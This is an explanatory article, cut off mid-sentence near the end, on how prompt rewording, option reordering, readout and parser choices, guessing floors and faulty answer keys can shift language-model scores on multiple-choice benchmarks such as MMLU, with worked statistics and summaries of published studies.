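# Whether a benchmark score that changes with the prompt reflects ability or guessing

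## Why a reworded question can change a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the score is the percentage of questions for which the model picks the correct answer from the options given. That score often changes when someone alters the prompt (the text the model receives) in a way that should make no difference. Suppose a model gets 30% on a test of 100 questions with four options each. An evaluator then rewords the questions without changing the correct answers, and the same model gets 38%.

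The model may have answered more questions correctly because of the new wording. But guessing at random among four options earns 25% on average (the chance level), so both scores are low enough that lucky guesses could account for much of them. The program that reads the model's answers may also have handled the two runs differently.

### MMLU and the ways to perturb it

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most widely used multiple-choice benchmarks. The MMLU test set has 14,079 items, each consisting of a question and four answer options. The items cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 items per subject. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam.

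Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, then a new model from OpenAI, with prompts that named the subject, gave up to five solved questions from it, and ended with a new question and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the researchers took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer. A rule like this for turning a model's output into a chosen option is called a readout. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, the three smaller versions scored near 25%, and human crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%.

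A perturbation is a change to the prompt that should leave the correct answer the same. One sample question in the MMLU paper is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23, and the correct answer is B. Five common perturbations would change this question as follows.

| Perturbation | The item after the change | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
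| Rewording | "The list 25, 26, ..., 100 contains how many numbers?" | B (76) |
| Reformatting | Same words, but "B." in place of "(B)", or each option on its own line | B (76) |
| Reordering the options | A: 76, B: 75, C: 22, D: 23 | A (76) |
| Relabelling | 1: 75, 2: 76, 3: 22, 4: 23 | 2 (76) |
| Different worked examples | Item unchanged, but other solved items stand before it, or none | B (76) |

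Rewording is the riskiest of these because it can change how hard the question is. The option 75 catches anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends. A version that adds "including both 25 and 100" has the same correct answer but tells the reader to count both ends, so a higher score on it would partly reflect an easier question.

The other changes look more innocent, but each can change a model's answers. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an item about which animal does not lay eggs, where changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt turned a model's correct B into an incorrect A. Worked examples also matter. The largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU with none and about six points higher with five. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024)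 tested reordering by keeping the correct answer at D in every item and swapping only the contents of A and B. The models' answers still changed by more than chance would explain, according to a chi-squared test. The accuracy gaps were larger for GPT-3.5-turbo than for the stronger GPT-4.

### Four explanations for a changed score

A reworded question may change the score because the scoring program reads the model's answers differently, even though they are equally good. Many evaluations let a model write freely and then search the text for a letter. If the old wording led the model to write "there are 76 of them", the program finds no letter and marks the item wrong, even if 76 is correct. If the new wording leads the model to write just "B", the letter for 76, the score rises although the answer is the same. The way a program scores unreadable answers can distort the result even more.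 *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of small models, examines a rule that counts every unreadable answer as an A. The rule marks those answers correct whenever the correct letter is A, and in one case it added 23.7 points to the score.

The score may also change because the model guesses differently. On an item that the model cannot solve, the probabilities of the four letters may be close together, so a trivial change in the prompt can make a different letter the most probable. The model might well choose the same letter again if given the same prompt, but the choice has no connection with the correct answer, so it affects the score as a random guess would. Rewording 100 items amounts to guessing again on every item the model does not know, and the number of correct guesses can rise or fall by chance.

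The model may also have a letter preference, meaning it tends to choose certain letters or positions regardless of the options they hold. Suppose A is correct on 22 of 100 items in a subject and D is correct on 30. A model that knows nothing about the subject and always chooses A scores 22%. If a rewording makes it always choose D, it scores 30% but still knows nothing. Reordering the options has a similar effect because it moves correct answers onto the preferred letter or away from it.

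Finally, the model's ability or behaviour may have changed. Rewording a question does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so any knowledge stored in them remains. But it can change how the model uses that knowledge, by removing an ambiguity or by leading the model to work step by step where it had answered immediately. When the two scores come from two versions of a model, its ability may also differ. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) examined the claim that ChatGPT was getting worse over time and found no evidence that it had lost capability. Its behaviour had changed on certain prompts, and slightly different prompts still elicited the capability.

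Several of these explanations can apply to one result. A new prompt may make the answers easier to read and also change the model's guesses, and a letter preference can have the most effect on items where the model would otherwise guess. Some explanations take much more work to check than others. An evaluator can re-read saved outputs without running the model again, and can estimate how much of a score could be guessing with arithmetic alone. Exposing a letter preference requires running the same items with the options in several orders. A real change in ability or behaviour takes the most work to establish, because the evaluator must first rule out the other explanations. The checks below follow this order.

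### The alarms of 2023

Researchers had known for some years that prompts matter, but two papers from 2023 put startling numbers on it. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, looked at formatting alone. They wrote a grammar that generates different layouts of the same prompt by varying separators, spaces, capital letters and the style of numbering. They applied it to 53 tasks from a collection called Super-NaturalInstructions, 19 of them multiple-choice and the others classification. For each model and task they computed the spread, the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst:

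$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i)$$

where $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the formats tried. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the spread reached 76 points. That is the extreme. With ten randomly drawn formats per task, the median spread across models and settings was 7.5 points.

Their most striking example is a task in which the model sorts short passages into four types of stereotype. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing cannot explain the lower figure, since guessing among four types would get about 25%. Unreadable output cannot explain it either, because the scoring method ranked the valid answers by probability and so always produced one of them. With the colons in place, something systematically steered the model towards wrong labels.

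The spread between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of formats tested, so it overstates what a single change usually does. Sclar and colleagues also measured single changes and found that 11% of small formatting changes moved accuracy by five points or more when the scoring method ranked the valid answers, compared with 24% when it required the output to begin with the expected answer. Part of a model's apparent sensitivity to formatting therefore depends on the scoring method.

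Changing the format could also reverse the ranking of two models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time. None of these tasks came from MMLU, but the paper cites a June 2023 post about that benchmark by the researcher Armen Aghajanyan. He reported that an in-house model scoring in the 40s gained 6 to 10 points when the prompt labelled the options "(A)" instead of "A".

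Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the options for GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT. In one example GPT-4 switched from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window" when three of the five options changed places. Across five sets of questions, three of them MMLU subjects, they reported gaps of about 13 to 75 percentage points. The figures for the MMLU subjects, with the worst and best accuracies worked out here from the losses and gains they report, are these:

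| Subject | Model | Original order | Worst orders | Best orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | GPT-4 | 57.0% | 27.0% | 80.0% |
| Abstract algebra | InstructGPT | 33.0% | 2.0% | 72.0% |
| High school chemistry | GPT-4 | 71.9% | 48.3% | 90.1% |
| High school chemistry | InstructGPT | 44.8% | 16.3% | 82.8% |
| Professional law | GPT-4 | 66.1% | 53.4% | 78.2% |
| Professional law | InstructGPT | 48.6% | 23.7% | 74.3% |

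These numbers compare the model's best and worst option orders, rather than measuring the effect of a single reshuffle. The experimenters used the correct answers to find the orders that helped or hurt the model most, so the gap is roughly the share of items that the model gets right under some orders and wrong under others. Four options have 24 possible orders. A model that guessed afresh each time would be right at least once with probability $1 - 0.75^{24}$, or 99.9%, and would almost never be right all 24 times, so its gap would be close to 100 points. A model that always chose A would also have a gap of 100 points, and both would average 25% over all the orders. A large gap is therefore good evidence that the model does not reliably know the answers to many of the items, but it does not distinguish guessing from a letter preference.

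Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that the model is unsure between its top two or three options and that position then influences which one it picks. As evidence, they found that the gap rises with the error rate, and that InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the items where GPT-4 was. Many of those items have two options close in meaning, such as "overpriced" and "expensive" for goods in a shop. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and got a "yes" for over 94% of the sensitive items. That figure would be stronger evidence alongside the same figure for items where order made no difference.

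### Where the problem remains

The models in those papers are old, and findings about language models go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained in the fitted trend, and another 34% as weakened. The findings range from miscounted letters to flattery of the user, so these percentages do not show how prompt sensitivity in particular has changed. They are still a good reason not to quote a gap measured on InstructGPT as a fact about a current model. Recent papers can have the same problem. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

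The strongest models have largely saturated MMLU, getting so many items right that few remain for a reworded prompt to shift. But many evaluations use small or open models, whose scores still have room to move. Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models on multiple-choice items and found that smaller models were more sensitive to the prompt than larger ones, and that models without instruction tuning were more sensitive than those with it. Their measure tracks changes in how combinations of words contribute to a model's output, which can shift even when the chosen answer does not, so it does not predict how many points a model will lose. Other evaluations use new benchmarks that are hard for every model, where even the strongest models score low enough for guessing to matter.

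Scores on single subjects vary more by chance than the overall score because each subject has fewer questions. Eight points is about 1,100 questions on the whole of MMLU, but only eight on a subject with 100 questions. If a model only guessed, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about half a point on the full test and about six points on that subject. An eight-point change can therefore be ordinary in one of MMLU's 57 subjects, even though it would be remarkable in the overall score.

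Sensitivity to wording perhaps matters most when someone tests a model before and after modifying it. A developer may have trained the model further on medical texts, or tried to remove its knowledge of a dangerous topic, and the evidence that this worked is often a change of a few points in one or two subjects. That evidence is weak if rewording the questions changes the unmodified model's score by as much.

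## Checking how the answer was read and scored

When a score rises from 30% to 38%, the evaluator first has to find out which readout produced each score and whether another reasonable readout would show the same change.

### Reading one answer in several ways

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an MMLU sociology item that asks when Marx thought religion would disappear. The correct option is C. The table below lists the options, slightly shortened, with probabilities invented here for illustration. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but for simplicity each word here counts as one token.

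| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the text | Log-probability of the text | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Church attendance fell below 15% | 0.10 | 5 | −12.0 | −2.40 |
| B: People came to trust science and technology more | 0.34 | 8 | −16.0 | −2.00 |
| C: A socialist revolution removed the need for capitalist ideology | 0.31 | 9 | −15.3 | −1.70 |
| D: A trend of moral individualism took hold | 0.05 | 7 | −16.1 | −2.30 |

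The usual MMLU readout takes the most probable letter, so it picks B, which is wrong. The four letters' probabilities add up to only 0.80. The readout ignores the other 0.20, which belongs to responses that open differently, such as with "Sure".

A second readout compares the options' texts. The program adds each option to the prompt in turn and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The products are tiny, so programs add logarithms instead:

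$$S(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of option $o$. Each extra token lowers the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage, and the short option A wins. Dividing $S(o)$ by the number of tokens $n$ corrects for length, and then C wins.

The evaluator can also let the model write out its answer. Suppose it writes "Sure! Marx expected religion to fade once a socialist revolution had come." A parser (a program that extracts the answer by a fixed rule) finds no option letter and marks the item wrong. A parser that ignores capitalization might even read the article "a" as option A. Another language model, given the question, the correct answer and this response, would probably mark it correct. The same model can therefore get this item right or wrong depending only on how its answer is read.

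### How far the readout moves MMLU scores

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran 11 open models on MMLU under more than 20 settings to see whether small changes would reorder a leaderboard. They shuffled the options, put the correct answer at the same position in every item, and replaced the letters A to D with other symbols. They also changed the instruction and the worked examples, and in some runs included the answer itself in the examples. They compared three scoring methods. Symbol scoring compares the probabilities of the option letters. Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the length-corrected probabilities of the options' texts. Cloze scoring also compares the texts, but the prompt doesn't list the options together.

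These are some of the accuracies that Alzahrani and colleagues report without worked examples:

| Model | Symbol | Hybrid | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 73.4% | 59.5% | 49.3% |
| Llama-2-70b | 65.4% | 55.1% | 48.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| phi-2 | 54.5% | 38.5% | 40.7% |
| Llama-2-7b | 41.8% | 37.8% | 40.8% |

Switching from symbol to hybrid scoring lowers Yi-34B's score by 14 points and Llama-2-7b's by four, although the prompt is identical. Yi-34B's lead over Llama-2-7b shrinks from 32 points under symbol scoring to less than nine under cloze scoring. The scoring method doesn't explain all of that change, because the model cannot compare the options under cloze scoring, which makes the task harder.

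Alzahrani and colleagues report that models moved by up to eight places in the ranking. Their accuracies show a move of that size for Llama-2-7b-chat, which rose from tenth to second when B was the correct answer to every item, a change that rewards a preference for the letter B. Changing only the scoring method moved models by at most five places, with Yi-6B falling from third to eighth under cloze scoring. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences, as Yi-6B began only 0.01 points ahead of the model in fourth place. Small changes to the instruction had little effect. Leaving out the subject's name, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", changed no model's score by more than 1.4 points.

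A model may also know which option is right but fail to produce its letter. Lieberum and colleagues compared the two kinds of scoring on three sizes of Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Model size (parameters) | Scored by letter | Scored by option text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

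The 7-billion-parameter model seems to know almost nothing when scored by letter, but its 32% when scored by text is well above chance on a benchmark of this size. The researchers concluded that the model has some of the knowledge but cannot connect an option to its letter. They supported this with an artificial test that required no knowledge, only choosing the option that contained a given token. Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance on it. Some of the 32% may not reflect knowledge, however, because text scoring can favour an option that merely sounds natural.

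Models trained to chat cause a different problem, because they often start their reply with something other than a letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six such models to answer MMLU items with a single letter. They compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer the model went on to write. The two disagreed on 51.4% of items for Llama-2-7b-chat and on 9.0% for the larger Mixtral. Llama-2-7b-chat scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a much larger gap for Gemma-7b, which often begins its reply by repeating the word "Answer:". It scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer.

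Scoring written answers can also cause problems. Llama-2-7b-chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so it failed the subject completely when scored on its written answers. First-token scoring still extracted a choice from each refusal. An evaluator interested in stored knowledge might prefer the first-token score, but a user would have received no answers. Parsers can also misread answers. On a set of opinion survey questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that simple string matching identified the chosen option 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a classifier they trained on 1,000 labelled answers.

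### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a scoring artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three models from OpenAI and Google. Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA cover school science, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. Their twelve prompt templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the form of reply requested.

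The study scored the open models' multiple-choice answers in two ways. One compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, and the other had a grading model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check the model's written response against the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the grading model, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

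The 25% score is chance level, but the model's written answers were nearly all correct, so the probability readout had evidently failed on some templates. For example, one template asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option", so its first token should not be an answer letter.

The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, and averaged it over pairs of templates. The average rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems with free-form answers, it was 0.96 with both rule-based scoring and a grading model. The rule-based scorer for MATH simplifies expressions before comparing them, so a careful rule can do as well as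 a grading model.

This is strong evidence that bad scoring can create large swings, but it does not show that the models' answers were stable. One method uses the model's probabilities and the other uses its written text, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model write rather than from better scoring, as the first-token studies suggest.

The human check in the same paper also complicates the conclusion, because Gemma-2's answers to hard items still changed with the prompt when people marked them. Three students marked its answers to 50 items from each multiple-choice benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the items were right under every template or wrong under every template, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy can stay almost constant despite these changes, because gains on some items cancel losses on others.

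Moreover, none of the 12 templates changed the order of the options. Wang, Hu and colleagues did change it, on MMLU, and compared the readouts under the same perturbations. They measured inconsistency by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of runs that gave answer $a$. Entropy is 0 when every run gives the same answer, 0.81 when three of four runs agree, and 2 when four runs give four different answers. The averages were:

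| Model | Options reordered, first token | Options reordered, written answer | Letters swapped in the question, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2-7b | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Reading the written answer removed about a third of the inconsistency for three of the models and none for Mistral-7b. Reordering the options had a larger effect than typos or swapped letters and words in every case. That comparison somewhat overstates the relative effect of reordering, though, because for the other perturbations the researchers first took a majority vote over five option orders, which smooths out some of the variation.

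Grading models are also sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 of them the same items under two wordings of the grading instruction. Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points when the models judged whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from one to five. These figures exclude the disagreement that appeared when the wording stayed the same.

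Matching a response to a known correct option is easier. In the check by Hua and colleagues, the grading model agreed almost perfectly with the students on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. The choice of grader can still matter. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and 2.0 points when Gemini graded its own. In the survey test by Wang, Ma and colleagues, an untrained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model identified only 35% of the choices correctly, fewer than simple string matching did.

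### A stricter scorer reverses a verdict

A change of parser can reverse a study's conclusion. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026), cited above as *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts*, tested Qwen3-14B on 799 items of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per item. The model answered with its reasoning mode off in one setup. In the other, it first reasoned for up to 512 tokens, and if it ran out, it answered again with reasoning off. Xu and Chen had decided beforehand to call the setup without reasoning adequate if it scored at most five points below the other.

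The main scorer gave 52.2% for the simpler setup and 53.8% for the other. The interval around the difference ran from 0.3 to 3.3 points, so the simpler setup passed, but it failed under a stricter scorer. The stricter scorer accepts only a bare letter, an explicit statement such as "the answer is C", or an exact copy of one option. The main scorer also removes formatting marks and accepts replies that open with a letter followed by a bracket or full stop.

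Their figures imply that the stricter scoring rules changed the difference between the two setups by at least 27 items, even though the model's outputs were the same. Under the main scorer, the difference was about 13 items. Under the strict scorer, the simpler setup failed, which means it was more than five points behind, or at least 40 items. The setups can differ only on the roughly 105 of 799 items where the model finished reasoning within 512 tokens, because both use the same answer on the rest. Of the 13 planned verdicts for this model, this was the only one that the strict scorer reversed.

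### Checking a change in practice

The evaluator should begin by counting the unparsed answers under each prompt. Suppose the score rose from 30% to 38% on 100 items, with 12 answers unparsed under the old prompt and two under the new one, all marked wrong. If every unparsed answer were right, the scores would be 42% and 40%. Depending on how many were right under each prompt, the true change could be anything from a loss of four points to a gain of ten.

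Accuracy far below chance is another warning of a possible scoring error. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) describes a scoring path that looked for numbers in the answers to MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are letters. Only 444 of 12,032 items were marked correct, even though an item counted as correct if any of several candidate answers was right.

The next step is to report accuracy over all items, with unparsed answers counted as wrong, and again over the scorable items alone. The two can point in opposite directions. These figures, worked out here from the results of Xu and Chen, compare Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro with reasoning cut off at 512 tokens and with reasoning off:

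| | Reasoning cut off at 512 tokens | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Answers parsed | 107 of 799 | 767 of 799 |
| Accuracy over all items | 12% | 52% |
| Accuracy over its own parsed answers | 90% | 54% |
| Accuracy over the 107 items parsed in both | 90% | 77% |

The 90% covers only the items that the model could finish in 512 tokens, and those were mostly easy. With reasoning off, it still got 77% of them right. The fairest comparison of answer quality uses only the items that were scorable in both setups, which here leaves a gap of 13 points. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports results both over all 1,273 questions and over those with valid answers from both configurations. Changing the parser also changes which items are scorable, as *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) warns, so percentages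 from two parsers may cover different sets of items.

Xu and Chen point out that the MMLU-Pro benchmark's own scorer replaces an unreadable answer with a randomly chosen option instead of marking it wrong. With 87% of answers unparsed and a chance level of about 11%, that rule would raise the 12% score in the table to around 21%.

The evaluator should then rescore the stored outputs with a second method, such as a more lenient parser or a grading model. This is especially useful when comparing two versions of a model, because training can change the form of the answers. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) applied a strict and a lenient parser to the same outputs. After one model was trained further, the strict parser failed on 13.2% of its answers and the lenient parser on 0.5%, because the model had switched to an equivalent opening word. For 12 frontier models, the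 two parsers failed equally often.

Rescoring is possible only if the evaluator has kept the full responses or, for a probability readout, the letter probabilities. Comparing option texts instead of letters requires running the model again. The record should also identify the exact scorer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that nobody can reproduce a score exactly without it.

Finally, someone should read a sample of the items whose mark changed, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Reading catches errors that two similar parsers share. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, read the items that models kept failing and found correct answers in the wrong form, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". It then gave nine such items a fixed set of options and ran the models again, and the persistent failures on those items fell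 from 107 to 16. Some of that drop may be because the options made the questions easier.

For a subject with 100 items, the changed items are usually few enough to read in full. For a larger set, reading 30 chosen at random is a reasonable start. If scoring errors had caused 10% of the changes, a sample of 30 would have only about a 4% chance of missing them all ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$).

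## Finding how much of a score could be guessing

Once the evaluator trusts the scoring, they can calculate how many of the correct answers could be luck. The example is still the model whose score rose from 30% to 38% on 100 four-option items.

### The know-or-guess model

The know-or-guess model assumes that a language model either knows an item or picks at random among its options. Let $k$ be the share of items it knows and $m$ the number of options. It gets every known item right, plus one in $m$ of the others, so its expected accuracy is

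$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

Solving for $k$ gives the known share behind an observed accuracy:

$$k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

With four options, a score of 38% gives $k = 0.13/0.75$, or about 17%, and a score of 80% gives $0.55/0.75$, or about 73%. The table shows how much of each score would come from lucky guesses under the guessing model.

| Score | Known items per 100 | Lucky guesses per 100 | Luck as a share of correct answers |
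|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 23 | 78% |
| 38% | 17 | 21 | 54% |
| 80% | 73 | 7 | 8% |

Educational testers call this the correction for guessing, and it appears in AI research under several names. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) apply the formula to MMLU and call it Cohen's kappa. The microeconomics benchmark *STEER-ME* (2025) gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts $1/(m-1)$ for a wrong one, and the average of those points is also $k$.

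The correction makes a score easier to interpret but no more reliable. With four options, it increases every difference by a third, including the part due to luck, so the rise of 8 points becomes a rise of 10.7 points in the known share.

### How far luck can move a score

A guesser expects 25% on four-option items but will rarely score exactly that. If the guesses are independent, the number of correct ones follows a binomial distribution, and the accuracy over $n$ items has a standard deviation of

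$$\sqrt{\frac{(1/m)(1 - 1/m)}{n}}$$

For 100 items with four options this is 4.3 points. The exact probability that a guesser gets at least $x$ items right is

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{j=x}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{j} \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-j}$$

On 100 items, a pure guesser lands between 17% and 34% about 96% of the time. It reaches 30% or more with a probability of 15%, and 38% or more with a probability of 0.27%, or about once in 360 attempts. The range narrows with the square root of the number of items:

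| Items | Standard deviation | Usual range for a guesser | Probability of 30% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 17% to 34% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 22% to 28% | 0.02% |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 0.4 points | 24.3% to 25.7% | practically zero |

So the old score of 30% is unremarkable for a guesser on 100 items, while 38% is hard to reach by guessing alone. (It is easier for the best of several guessers, which matters when someone reports only the most successful of many prompts.)

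The model may have known no more under the new wording. Suppose it knew the same 12 items both times and guessed on the other 88. Its expected score is 12 + 22 = 34%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, because only the guessed items vary. Scores of 30% and 38% are each about one standard deviation from 34%, so the same knowledge could easily produce both. Under the know-or-guess model, a score of 38% is compatible with anything from about 6 to 27 known items.

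### When guessing earns more or less than 1/m

These calculations assume that a model with no knowledge of the subject scores $1/m$. On a real benchmark, the floor (the score a model can get without working out the answer) may differ from $1/m$.

One reason is an uneven answer key, which rewards a model that always picks the most common letter. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. The correct answer is A on 28.9% of them and D on 21.5%, so always choosing A earns almost four points more than random guessing. Answer keys for small subjects can be more uneven by chance. If an examiner drew the correct letter at random for each of 100 items, the most common letter would be correct on about 30 on average, which equals the old score in the example.

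When the number of options varies between items, the chance level is the average of $1/m$ over the items. For example, 60 items with four options and 40 with three have a chance level of 28.3%, not 25%. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual arts, corrects each item for its own number of options before averaging. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) also used questions with varying numbers of options, and found that a small LLaMA model's score of 31.0% was not significantly above guessing.

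More seriously, a model can sometimes work out the answer from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, removed the questions from three benchmarks and showed four open models only the options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, for the largest LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so LLaMA-2 may have told them apart by their style.

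Balepur and colleagues tested for memorized test items by keeping the question and making the options useless, for example by leaving them blank. Accuracy barely rose above the baseline, which is evidence against memorization as the main explanation. When the models saw only the options, they could sometimes work out the missing question. In 43 cases from the school science benchmark ARC, LLaMA-2 inferred an answerable question and chose the correct option, and 42% of those inferred questions had the same meaning as the original. Answering correctly without the question can therefore involve some reasoning and knowledge.

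Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, ran a similar test on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They replaced every token of the question with a mask and averaged the accuracies over the models, using 1,000 items per benchmark:

| Benchmark | With the question | Question masked |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% |
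| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% |

If the guessing floor for MMLU is 32.5% rather than 25%, the share of questions the model knows, given its score of 60.2%, falls from 47% to 41%. On HellaSwag, the corresponding change in the floor lowers the share from 64% to 36%.

Ovcharov found that stronger models can get much more from the options. With the question hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 38.3% over eight random option orders. It got 1,419 items right all eight times, while random guessing would average 0.2. One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently, and its options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of the law, so someone who knows the civil code could recognize it without seeing the question.

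Ovcharov then removed the items Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders. Without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%. Most of the other models did no better than their letter preferences alone would predict. An evaluator therefore has to measure the options-only floor with the model under test, because a weaker model's floor may be far too low.

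The format of the options also affects how well a model can guess. On LEXam, a benchmark from Swiss university law exams, Ovcharov used four-option items whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without seeing the question.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not significantly raise accuracy for GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash when they saw only the answer options. But the options can still affect how a model reasons when it also sees the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple choice was a good proxy for real performance only when models reasoned before seeing the options.

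### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key usually pull scores down. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts check 100 items from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's items contain an error, but the errors are unevenly spread. In Virology, 57 of the 100 items were faulty. Of these, 33 had the wrong option marked as correct, and the other 24 were unclear, or had several correct answers or none. The experts found no errors in nine subjects.

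A wrong key does nothing to a random guesser, who still has a one-in-four chance of picking whichever option the key names. It penalizes the model that knows the answer. If a share $w$ of the keys is wrong and the errors have nothing to do with what the model knows, expected accuracy becomes

$$p = k(1-w) + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

With $w = 0.33$, a model that knows half the items scores 46%, and the ordinary correction would estimate that it knows only 28%. A model that knows everything scores 67%. The results in *Are We Done with MMLU?* are consistent with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the Virology items and 91% on the sound items alone.

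Errors in the answer key do not always lower scores, however. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty items than on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorized the published answers. For a subject with many known errors, it is safest to also report the score on the sound items alone.

### Partial knowledge and false beliefs

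A model may be able to rule out some options without knowing which of the others is correct, so items do not divide neatly into known and unknown. If a model rules out one wrong option on 72 items and two on the other 28, and guesses among the rest, its expected score is $72/3 + 28/2 = 38\%$. The correction would then give 17 known items, although the model knows none outright. The known share is therefore better read as a summary of how far the model beats chance than as a count of facts it knows.

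A model can also be confidently wrong. If it holds a false belief on a share $b$ of the items and chooses a wrong option every time, its accuracy becomes

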